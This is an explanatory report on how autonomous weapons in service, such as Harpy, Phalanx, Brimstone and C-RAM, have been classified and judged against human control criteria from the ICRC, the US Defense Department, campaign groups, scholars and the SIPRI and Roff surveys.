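# How weapons in service such as Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone have been judged against human control criteria

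## What is being judged when a weapon is scored for human control?

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used weapons that fit or nearly fit this description for decades. Since about 2012, research institutes, campaign groups, scholars and governments have re-examined these weapons to work out how much control people keep over them. Diplomats are discussing rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and an overly broad rule would cover equipment that many navies and armies already rely on.

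The Harpy and the Phalanx show why it is hard to score a weapon for human control. The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. Its users send it to an area, where it circles until it picks up the signal of a listed type of radar, then dives into that radar. They do not know beforehand which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun on the deck of a warship. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, while the crew watches and can switch it off.

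Whether Phalanx or Harpy ranks higher for human control can depend on what the assessor counts. An assessor who counts chances to interrupt an attack will rank Phalanx higher, because its crew can stop it, though they may have only seconds to do so. An assessor who counts decisions that people had time to think about may well rank Harpy higher, because the people who launched it may have had hours to decide what kind of radar to attack, where and for how long.

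### The weapons

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area looking for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. It is also an anti-radiation weapon because it homes in on radar emissions.

The Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a gun or missile mount that defends a ship or base against threats at short range. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job at sea, and Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM) systems defend bases on land.

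Fire-and-forget missiles need no guidance from their operator after launch. Some can also lock on after launch, which means the seeker finds its target only once the missile is in the air. One of these is the British Brimstone, which aircraft fire at vehicles.

The newest group comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot flies a small, cheap drone by radio most of the way, and software steers it through the last part. This terminal guidance lets the attack continue when jamming cuts the radio link.

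### How a sensor-triggered attack unfolds

People exercise much of their control before anything is launched. They give the weapon a target profile, a stored set of sensor characteristics that triggers an attack when something matches it. These profiles tend to be crude. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that software often recognises tanks by their shape and height, missiles by their speed or radio emissions, and submarines by their sound. The software cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in the field. People also limit the attack in advance. For loitering weapons, they set the area, the loitering time and the category of target.

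After activation, a sensor registers an emission, an echo or a shape, and the software compares it with the profile. False detections become more common in bad weather and against a cluttered background. Even a correct match establishes very little because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, existing systems ignore whatever falls outside the profile and cannot tell whether civilians surround the target. A radar beside a school matches as well as one in an empty desert. A person therefore has to judge the surroundings, and has to do so beforehand if nobody is watching when the match occurs.

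When several objects match at once, the machine needs a rule for choosing among them. The Phalanx evaluates threats by itself before it tracks and fires. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence calculates where an incoming projectile will land and may recommend letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value. The final step is engagement, when the gun fires or the munition dives. The Phalanx adds a check on whether it has destroyed the target, and Sari notes that its whole cycle, from search to that check, runs without operator input.

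A weapon's score depends partly on what a person can do once it is active. Some designs need an operator to approve each attack. In others, the operator watches and can call off the attack. With a fire-and-forget missile, the operator's part is normally over at launch, so any control lies in choosing where, when and at what to fire.

C-RAM shows how human involvement can extend across the sequence. A speaker at an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and reported in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), explained that C-RAM's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate the zones in which the system will fire. The commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it while it runs and can deactivate it at any time.

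The word "select" is ambiguous throughout this sequence. Sari observes that an operator typically picks a category of target and the machine then finds an instance of it. If "select" covers both acts, the operator and the machine share the selection, but if it covers only the second, the machine selects alone and the definition leaves out the human contribution. The same ambiguity arises in the treaty talks, where states argue over "identify" as well as "select".

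### Three sets of labels

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system by the functions that matter most for control, selecting and attacking targets, which it calls critical functions. In its 2016 wording, selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking covers any use of force, from neutralising a target to destroying it. The ICRC's shorter 2026 wording, which Sari quotes, describes weapons that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention".

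The US categories come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, proposed a third scheme in 2012 that classes weapons by whether humans are in, on or out of "the loop".

| Scheme | Category | What puts a weapon in the category |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Autonomous weapon system | It selects and engages targets without human intervention |
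| Department of Defense | Autonomous | Once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |
| Department of Defense | Operator-supervised autonomous | It is autonomous, but its design lets operators end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Department of Defense | Semi-autonomous | Its intended use is against only those individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected |
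| Human Rights Watch | Human in the loop | It selects targets and delivers force only with a human command |
| Human Rights Watch | Human on the loop | It does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it |
| Human Rights Watch | Human out of the loop | It does so without any human input or interaction |

The categories in the three schemes do not match, because each scheme treats human supervision differently. The US category of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones, so a gun stays in the category even if its crew can stop it. The ICRC has a single category and does not class supervised weapons separately. Human Rights Watch uses supervision to separate one category from another.

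The semi-autonomous category is the hardest to pin down because it depends on how people use the weapon. The Department of Defense counts fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous only if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its view are ones an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks can count as a chosen group, but a model of tank cannot. The same missile therefore seems to be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column they have identified, and autonomous when they fire it into an area to find any tank of a given model.

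The loop categories also don't specify which human actions count as input. Somebody always launches or switches on a weapon, so a weapon can be out of the loop only if "without any human input" means input after activation. Even then, it is unclear whether firing a missile that has yet to find its target counts as the human command that would put it in the loop.

People still confuse these schemes. Pentagon policy does not use the phrase "human in the loop", require such a human or ban autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis that predates the policy's 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revised directive still defines an operator as a person, although it drops the word "human" before "operator", which could look like a loosening.

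The American wording may change. The table uses the directive's January 2023 categories, but President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives the deadline as 90 days and argues that the weapon is no longer only the drone or munition that delivers the force, so the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data and picks targets. An assessor who accepted that would have to examine much more than the Harpy or the Phalanx itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough, though he too starts from the complaint that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

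### Function, classification and acceptability

Much of the disagreement about existing weapons comes from treating three questions as one. The first is about function, or what the machine does and what is left to people. The second is about classification, or what to call a weapon that works this way. The third is about acceptability, or whether the human role is good enough legally, ethically or as a matter of policy. Assessors answer this third question with human control criteria, which are stated conditions such as a bounded area or a chance to stop the attack.

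The C-RAM discussion at the ICRC meeting separated the questions unusually clearly. Nobody on record disputed the speaker's account of how the system worked, but participants disagreed about whether to call it and similar weapons "highly automated", "semi-autonomous" or "autonomous". One participant suggested examining instead which features of the human role, including limits in time and space, kept the use of these weapons lawful. Others doubted that anyone could intervene at the speed the system works, and were told that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. That limits how long people are exposed to a mistake but does not establish whether they could catch one.

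Calling a weapon autonomous does not determine whether it is acceptable. The ICRC stressed that its definition of autonomous weapons was not a proposed prohibition and that it includes weapons that raise no particular legal problem. The United States, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General under a General Assembly resolution of December 2023, explained that it had written its own definition to describe weapons like the Phalanx and the Aegis naval defence system, which it regards as uncontroversial.

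The same submission also describes the opposite case, in which an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. The United States argues that this operator exercises little if any judgement over the use of force. The weapon clearly has a human in the loop, but few people would call the human's role adequate. The United States concludes that judgement matters more than control, which is why its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". One can accept the example but reject the conclusion, since those who demand meaningful control also want more than a reflex.

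### Who assesses, and why

Diplomats are most concerned with what a possible treaty would cover. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), more recently in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). SIPRI surveyed existing weapons to give those delegates concrete cases, and hoped that experience with these weapons would suggest what meaningful human control might consist of. Some participants at the ICRC meeting thought that a definition covering weapons states already consider lawful was too broad a basis for regulation. Another replied that a broad definition was the way to find out which features make a weapon lawful. Both views can be right, because a definition used to study weapons can be broader than one used to regulate them.

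A defence ministry classifies weapons to decide who must approve them. Under the US Department of Defense's directive, most new autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select and engage objects and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so classifying a weapon as autonomous can add a good deal of paperwork.

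Campaigners want to show where a line must be drawn. Human Rights Watch published its categories of human in, on and out of the loop in a report subtitled *The Case Against Killer Robots*. The British group Article 36 has pressed since 2013 for meaningful human control, which requires human involvement in an attack to be substantial rather than nominal.

Scholars often ask a narrower legal question. Sari examines the duty of those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. He reads the ICRC as saying that the user of an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launch. He argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object.

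## Which criteria have assessors applied, and what does each one ask?

Most assessors apply broader criteria than the duty to verify targets, the single legal rule that Sari examines. Many of these criteria grew out of the phrase "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace the phrase to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that pressing a fire button by reflex, like the operator in the United States' example, is not real control.

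Most weapons in service fall between those two cases, and the criteria are meant to identify which ones are under enough human control. Assessors disagree most about whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

### Knowing enough, and being able to stop

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises the first set of conditions, which Article 36 proposed in 2013. The people planning an attack had to have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why any particular object had been suggested as a target. An operator had to start the attack with a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the outcome.

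In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, proposed minimum standards much stricter than Article 36's. They required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any changes since planning. The commander also had to take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly. A missile that nobody can recall could not meet these standards, although it could meet Article 36's conditions if a well-informed crew fired it.

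Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, side firmly against the abort requirement. They point out that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling, and that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. A definition that human beings have almost never met in war, they argue, says little about what is new in autonomous weapons. Their own standard has three parts, and they treat all three as essential:

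- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

The amount of information a person needs depends on the decision they are making. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the staff who chose it, and each is then responsible for their own decisions. Horowitz and Scharre mainly assess how people use a weapon, although the third part of the standard covers the weapon itself. They leave open whether control should apply to each attack, to the rules of engagement that senior commanders set, or to the weapon's design.

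They judge whole classes of weapons rather than individual models. They consider fire-and-forget weapons to be under effective control because trained operators understand how the weapon will behave and what its limits are. They reach the same conclusion about the supervised defences that at least 30 countries have, because people set the rules of engagement and, as with C-RAM, can switch the system on and off.

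Horowitz and Scharre based their standard on how armed forces already use weapons, so familiar weapons were always likely to pass. That is reasonable for finding out what future weapons might change, but less helpful for judging whether people control the existing ones. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this in their footnotes as a real example of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is held responsible. Patriot was not a new weapon at the time. Long and accepted service is therefore not proof that the people using a weapon control it well.

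### Checklists without a pass mark

Article 36 returned to the subject with a much longer list of questions in its discussion paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017). It wrote them for weapon reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that states must carry out under article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the group takes its name. The questions fall under four headings:

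- On the technology: are the parts that identify, select and apply force to targets predictable, reliable and transparent enough? Is it clear how the system puts objects into target categories?
- On information: is the target profile specific enough, and do people understand it? Which military objects fit the profile, and which other objects or persons might? Can a commander limit the area and the time tightly enough to judge what the weapon may do there, and whether a change in circumstances could make an attack illegal? Are the physical effects appropriate when nobody knows exactly when or where the weapon will strike?
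- On judgement and intervention: how long can the system run, and how many times can it apply force? What does it report to the commander? Can the commander deactivate it or change its settings once it is running?
- On accountability: do the system and its procedures allow for command responsibility? Does somebody also answer for its technical performance?

Assessors examine a weapon together with the procedures for its use. Article 36 also calls for a new review when a system's parts or software change. If an armed drone that a person controls directly were reconfigured to take weapon-release instructions from a separate computer, reviewers would have to examine the whole arrangement again.

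The paper gives no rule for deciding whether a weapon passes. Article 36 calls its questions "subsidiary tests" and expects reviewers to weigh them together, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter operating time than one with a narrow profile. The group plainly regards the chance to intervene after launch as part of control, but it doesn't make a veto an absolute condition. A reviewer could perhaps pass a missile that nobody can recall if its flight were short and its target profile narrow, though Article 36 doesn't say so. It names no existing weapon as passing or failing.

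This flexibility is sensible for a list that has to cover weapons not yet designed, but it also means that two honest reviewers can give the same answer to every question and still disagree about the result. Article 36 accepts that the questions are not enough on their own. It wants states to adopt a legal obligation to ensure human control, because without one a reviewer would have no specific basis for asking the questions.

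Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arrived at another checklist by reading what everyone else had proposed. Kwik went through official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, looked for features they had in common, and arranged these into five facets:

- Awareness, meaning that the operator and the commander understand the weapon and the situation on the ground.
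- Weaponeering, a military term for matching a weapon to a target.
- Context control, or limits on the circumstances in which the weapon operates.
- Predictability, or how well people can foresee what the weapon will do.
- Accountability for the result.

The facets follow the order in which armed forces plan an attack. Awareness guides the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits allow people to predict what will happen, and accountability depends on all the earlier steps. According to Kwik, awareness can fail when the person in control does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly. Any of these failures can undermine the later steps. For example, someone who could not foresee what a weapon would do may lack the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires.

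One of the article's peer reviewers raised the idea that predictability and accountability are goals rather than facets of control. A commander can exercise awareness, weaponeering and context control before an attack, hoping to achieve predictability and accountability. An assessor using the list this way might find that a weapon scores well on all three actions and still behaves unpredictably, perhaps because the environment changed.

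Kwik's framework was designed for commanders planning an attack, not for grading weapon models, and it has no pass mark. Its five facets do not include a veto after launch, although a commander who expected to intervene would need the awareness to do it properly.

### Limits that can make up for missing supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, starts from the problem that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the user does not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. The study concludes that the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack.

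People can meet this requirement in three ways. They can limit the weapon by restricting its target type, operating area, running time and physical effects, or by building in a mechanism that shuts it down if it strays or malfunctions. They can control the environment, for example by keeping civilian ships out of a zone or fencing off an area on land. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

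The right mixture depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the user. If an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision becomes unreliable and tighter limits on the weapon must compensate. If civilians may enter the area, warnings and barriers may not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues think that most foreseeable situations call for all three kinds of measure, so the user normally needs to be able to veto an attack after launch. They allow exceptions when the weapon attacks only objects and the other limits make the user certain enough that protected people and objects are not at risk. For weapons that attack people, they want more human involvement in all circumstances, because a soldier who surrenders becomes a protected person at once and a stored target profile may not register the change.

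Boulanin and colleagues' discussion of ethics points to a stricter standard. Some critics object to machines making any decisions about force, however good the outcome. Applied strictly, this view would require a person to reason about every use of force, which would rule out almost every autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for uninhabited military targets such as incoming missiles and rockets. The exception would favour close-in defences over weapons that attack radars or vehicles, which may have people in or near them.

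They also warn against relying on supervision alone. People lose concentration when they watch a machine for a long time, and they may trust it too readily. The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work the study draws on, proposed a formula for how many people a safe operation needs:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them. The final 1 is a safety officer. A single vehicle with a single payload therefore needs three people. One person with a stop button would not be enough, so supervision looks much more demanding under this formula than the phrase "human on the loop" suggests.

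Assessors judge the use of a weapon in a specific attack. SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 to see how control measures combine. Experts worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of measures suited all of them.

Boulanin and colleagues write that all existing autonomous weapons operate under some form of human control and that all are under direct human supervision, but they do not pass or fail particular models. The claim about supervision is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They describe landmines as arguably one of the oldest and crudest kinds of autonomous weapon and say that supervising them is impossible. They also say that most loitering munitions, not all, are meant to be supervised. It is safer to conclude that people place some limits on every existing autonomous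 weapon, which does not establish that the limits are adequate. Fences and warning signs, for example, failed to protect civilians from mines.

### Levels of supervision with a floor

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed five levels that describe how a person and a machine divide the work of choosing and attacking a target. In a 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt these levels with changes, mainly to levels 4 and 5, and add rules about when each level is acceptable.

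| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as part of the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Anywhere, as part of the default |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack | Targets that people identified during planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
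| 4 | Software selects and engages the target while a supervisor can override it and abort | Exclusively defensive weapons |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

The two scholars make levels 1 and 2 the default because they think human control should act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives and property. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the minimum level of control. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so they raise the required control back towards levels 1 and 2.

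Under this model, unlike the checklists, a weapon can clearly fail. The model accepts a specific human choice made before an attack in place of a veto during it. A missile that locks on to a target chosen by its operator is at level 1 even if nobody can recall it. At level 3, a person has to approve the target before the attack. A veto during the attack becomes essential only at level 4, where nobody has chosen or approved the individual target.

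It is difficult to say how narrowly the operator must define the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of enemy tanks. Each missile picks its own tank, which looks like level 5, but they assign the salvo to level 1 because the operator defined the mission so narrowly that the targeting decisions are plainly the operator's. The choice would no longer be a person's if the target were a few kilometres of road on which the operator believes there are some tanks. The levels don't show where between these two cases the change happens.

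A level also specifies who acts, but not how well they act. Boulanin and colleagues use a similar classification and warn that a weapon at level 2 or 3 is effectively autonomous if the operator only rubber-stamps its proposals. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this through training and design. Operators must learn where the weapon's assessments are unreliable, and the weapon must present its data in a form people can understand and give reasons for its recommendations. They consider weapons that fail these design conditions incompatible with meaningful human control. Yet they concede in a footnote that some defensive weapons may have to act too fast for people to follow, and suggest special rules for them. They accept level 4 for these same weapons, so their model sets the weakest requirements for a person's veto where the veto is hardest to use.

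The assessors consider a type of weapon in a particular use, and sometimes a single mode of a weapon. They judge Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German base defence system MANTIS acceptable at level 4 in their usual defensive role. In their view, Brimstone does not qualify for an exception when it is in the mode that searches an area for targets. They cite Harpy as an example of the loitering that calls for higher levels of control.

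### Scoring scenarios instead of weapons

Much of the argument over these criteria is about when humans must exercise control. The Dutch government favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control mainly when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for known, fixed targets, but find it far too permissive for a weapon that looks for targets after launch, especially among civilians. Boulanin and colleagues also insist that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

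*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), depicts the decisions that lead up to the use of force as an iceberg. Political choices are at the bottom, military planning is above them, and the weapon itself appears only at the visible tip. The paper gives the military purpose of each decision and the law that applies to it.

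The iceberg maps decisions but sets no passing threshold and no rule about vetoes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that it also leaves out situations of direct contact and self-defence. A ship's gun firing at an incoming missile seems to be one of these situations, so the iceberg is more useful for thinking about a planned Harpy or Brimstone attack than about Phalanx.

UNIDIR then asked experts to choose levels of control for themselves. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, report on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021, with 198 experts from 75 countries. UNIDIR divided the execution of an attack into five steps:

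- find the target
- fix and track it
- make the final checks before attacking
- engage
- assess the result

For each step, the experts chose among full direct control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop and a human off the loop. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was desirable, and legal experts what was permissible.

The experts did this for four fictional situations in a land war between two states. The situations varied in whether the target moved, whether people were in it, whether its location was known and how great the risk to civilians was. The experts did not score any real weapon, so the results are not an assessment of Harpy, Phalanx or any other model.

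The experts reached no consensus. They were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets, and they generally wanted the strictest control over engagement. But when the target's location was known and there was little or no risk to civilians, their choices for the engagement step were spread almost evenly across all four options, including no human supervision. The report nevertheless concludes that a system carrying out every step without human control would not be feasible, desirable or lawful. The two findings are compatible because people could still control the other steps. They suggest that many experts would accept an attack without a veto if people had exercised enough control beforehand.

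Persi Paoli and colleagues used the scores to start discussion, not as statistically significant data. Some participants complained that the scenarios left out enemy capabilities and the wider military situation. When the legal experts accepted control by approval or veto, they assumed that the operator and the weapon could stay in contact. That assumption leaves out the hard part of controlling a drone whose main attraction is that it keeps operating when the link fails.

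### Six common questions

These criteria overlap enough to be reduced to six questions that an assessor can ask about any weapon. The questions need careful wording, because a weapon can pass a loose version of a question and fail a strict one.

The target-type criterion requires only that a person decided what kind of thing the weapon may attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter and by default require a person to choose the individual target. Article 36 and Boulanin and colleagues both want limits on area and duration but give no figures in kilometres or minutes. A limit should therefore count only if it is tight enough for the weapon's user to judge what might happen within it.

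Knowing the surroundings and understanding the weapon are separate criteria, because a crew may know exactly how a missile's seeker reacts to a vehicle but have no idea whose vehicles are on the road. A stop button counts as human control only if someone has the time and information to use it before the weapon strikes.

The last criterion, accountability, is the easiest to meet on paper, since armed forces can always name a commander. Horowitz and Scharre propose a more useful test, which requires a clearly identifiable person who made the decision with enough information to be legally accountable for it.

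The six questions leave out some things that matter to particular assessors, including the size of the explosion and the special objection to machines that target people. Assessors also don't share a pass mark. Boulanin and colleagues let strong answers to some questions make up for a weak answer to another, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini set minimum levels, so the same six answers can lead to different verdicts. UNIDIR's work is not in the table because it provides an overview and a set of options but sets no conditions that a weapon must meet.

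| Question | Article 36 (2017) | Horowitz and Scharre | Boulanin and colleagues | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person fix the target type? | Yes, through a specific and well-understood profile | Only as part of an informed decision | Yes, as a limit on the weapon | Not enough by default, since a person should choose the target itself | Partly, through weaponeering |
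| Are there limits on area and duration? | Yes, tight enough for a commander to judge the effects | Useful in design, but not a separate condition | Yes, especially for mobile weapons | Helpful, but rarely enough alone | Yes, through context control |
| Does the user know what is likely to be there? | Yes | Yes, well enough to judge lawfulness | Yes, with reasonable certainty about effects | Yes, and the absence of civilians can justify level 3 | Yes, through awareness |
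| Does the user understand how the weapon reacts? | Yes, and the technology must be predictable | Yes, through testing and training | Yes | Yes, through training and understandable design | Yes, through awareness |
| Can someone stop it in time? | A factor, with no fixed minimum | Not required | Usually required, with narrow exceptions for attacks on objects | Required if nobody chose or approved the target | Not a separate facet |
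| Is someone answerable? | Yes, for command and for technical performance | Yes, an identifiable decision-maker | Yes, through judgement in the specific attack | Yes, as a main purpose of control | Yes, as the result of the other facets |

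## How have surveys of existing weapons been carried out, and what did they find?

To answer these six questions about a real weapon, an assessor needs to know facts such as what its sensor detects, how long it can fly and whether its crew can call it back. Diplomats had few such facts in the early years of the treaty talks. Conn (2016) reported in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that over three years of expert meetings, participants usually mentioned only two or three weapons in service, such as Harpy and C-RAM. The ICRC asked for more data, and several researchers compiled lists.

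The surveys cover between ten and 381 weapon systems, chosen in different ways. Most record what the weapons can do rather than how well people control them.

### SIPRI's dataset of 381 systems

The largest survey is the dataset that Boulanin and Verbruggen built for SIPRI. By April 2017 it held 381 systems from twelve of the largest arms-producing countries. A system qualified if it had some autonomy in at least one of five areas: moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems or monitoring its own condition.

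This rule admitted many unarmed systems, which make up 195 of the 381 in the dataset. SIPRI included them partly because armed forces might arm them later. Another 175 are armed, and the status of 11 is unclear. Of the 381, 225 are finished, 131 are under development, 11 were cancelled and 14 are of unknown status. The dataset therefore contains far fewer than 381 autonomous weapons in service.

Boulanin and Verbruggen used open sources such as industry guides, press reports and company websites, along with interviews. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of the information with a colour code. They recorded autonomy for each function separately and gave no system an overall score. Autonomous movement was the most common kind, with 277 systems able to move to some degree without an operator steering them. The important group for human control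 is the 154 systems with autonomous targeting functions, which cover anything from identifying a target to attacking it.

| What the system can do | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Its software helps to find or track targets, and a person decides whether to attack | 50 |
| It can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Its software helps a person, but it is unclear whether it can also attack by itself | 31 |
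| It is unarmed (23 systems) or of unknown armed status (1 system) | 24 |

Excluding the last row, there are 130 armed systems, of which 49 (38 per cent) could attack without direct human involvement. If all 31 unclear systems could do so too, the share would rise to 62 per cent. The open sources therefore did not show whether most of these weapons could fire without someone's approval. Most of the unclear systems are air defences, the class with the longest history of automatic fire.

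In a footnote to the figure of 49, Boulanin and Verbruggen write that they could not determine from open sources whether "these" systems had automated fire control. This contradicts the sentence the footnote is attached to, so they probably meant it for the 31 unclear systems. If it does apply to the 49, even the lower figure is a guess.

Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people generally supervise these defences and use the automatic mode only when an attack leaves no time for a human response.

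Some of the 49 may not have been in service. SIPRI examined 17 models of active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles that are about to hit an armoured vehicle. All 17 were designed to carry out every step from detection to firing by themselves, so they are presumably among the 49. Armed forces were using only seven. Three were still under development, one had been retired, and no one had formally acquired or used the other six.

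A survey of what weapons in service can do may classify a weapon differently from a survey of how people use it, as with one of the three models of robotic sentry gun that SIPRI found. These guns are turrets that detect people and can shoot at them. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its model, the Super aEgis II, to work entirely by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. According to DODAAM, every current user had chosen that mode.

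The same caution applies to SIPRI's finding that at least 89 countries have automatic air defences, 63 of them with more than one type. The accompanying map labels the weapons "automatic" or "semi-automatic", and their crews can often choose a mode in which a person approves every launch. The figure therefore includes every country known to own such weapons, whether or not it lets them fire without approval. Horowitz and Scharre's figure of at least 30 countries is lower, probably because they counted a narrower category.

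### What SIPRI left out

Two decisions about what to count affect how far SIPRI's results apply to missiles and small drones.

Boulanin and Verbruggen left guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, out of their dataset, mainly because mapping them would have been a study in itself. They also doubted that these munitions were autonomous weapons, because an operator normally assigns the target beforehand and the munition only has to reach it.

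That reason holds for most guided munitions, but not all. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a few missiles that are given a search area and a target type instead of a particular target, and compare them to loitering weapons. Brimstone was the only one in operation at the time. Their summary nevertheless calls loitering weapons the only offensive type known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. That claim is too strong, given their own account of Brimstone. The dataset also cannot show how common such missiles are.

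The second decision was to count a loitering munition only if it could loiter for more than 30 minutes. This excluded the American Switchblade, a small munition that flies for about ten minutes and is commonly classed as a loitering weapon. A short flight gives the surroundings less time to change after launch, which is a reason for a cut-off by duration, but location also matters. A user may find it harder to foresee what will happen in ten minutes over a town than in several hours over an empty desert.

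Under this rule, SIPRI found only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets with complete autonomy: Harpy, Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K. Israeli companies make all four. All except the original Harpy also have a mode that keeps an operator involved, and their users seem to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences.

### Roff's yes-or-no scores

In 2016, Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, answered the ICRC's request with a dataset of 284 weapon systems. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* lists the university's database as "Autonomy, Robotics & Collective Systems". Roff told Conn that she took the five largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany) and looked at the weapons that those countries had in service and that their leading manufacturers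 had made.

Taken literally, this rule excludes the Israeli Harpy, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the British Brimstone, but includes the Phalanx. Roff covered many of the guided munitions that SIPRI left out, and Boulanin and Verbruggen refer readers to her dataset for these. The two surveys therefore partly complement each other, but their totals can't simply be added together.

Roff coded each weapon on about 20 variables, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, put the number of capabilities at 18. For each variable, a weapon either had the capability or did not. Roff then grouped the answers into three indices:

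- Self-mobility covers a system's ability to move by itself.
- Self-direction covers its ability to identify targets.
- Self-determination covers its ability to set goals, plan and communicate.

She found that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, while few if any had self-determination. She also saw a trend towards better communications and target identification, as designers tried to build systems that could handle more tasks and vaguer ones.

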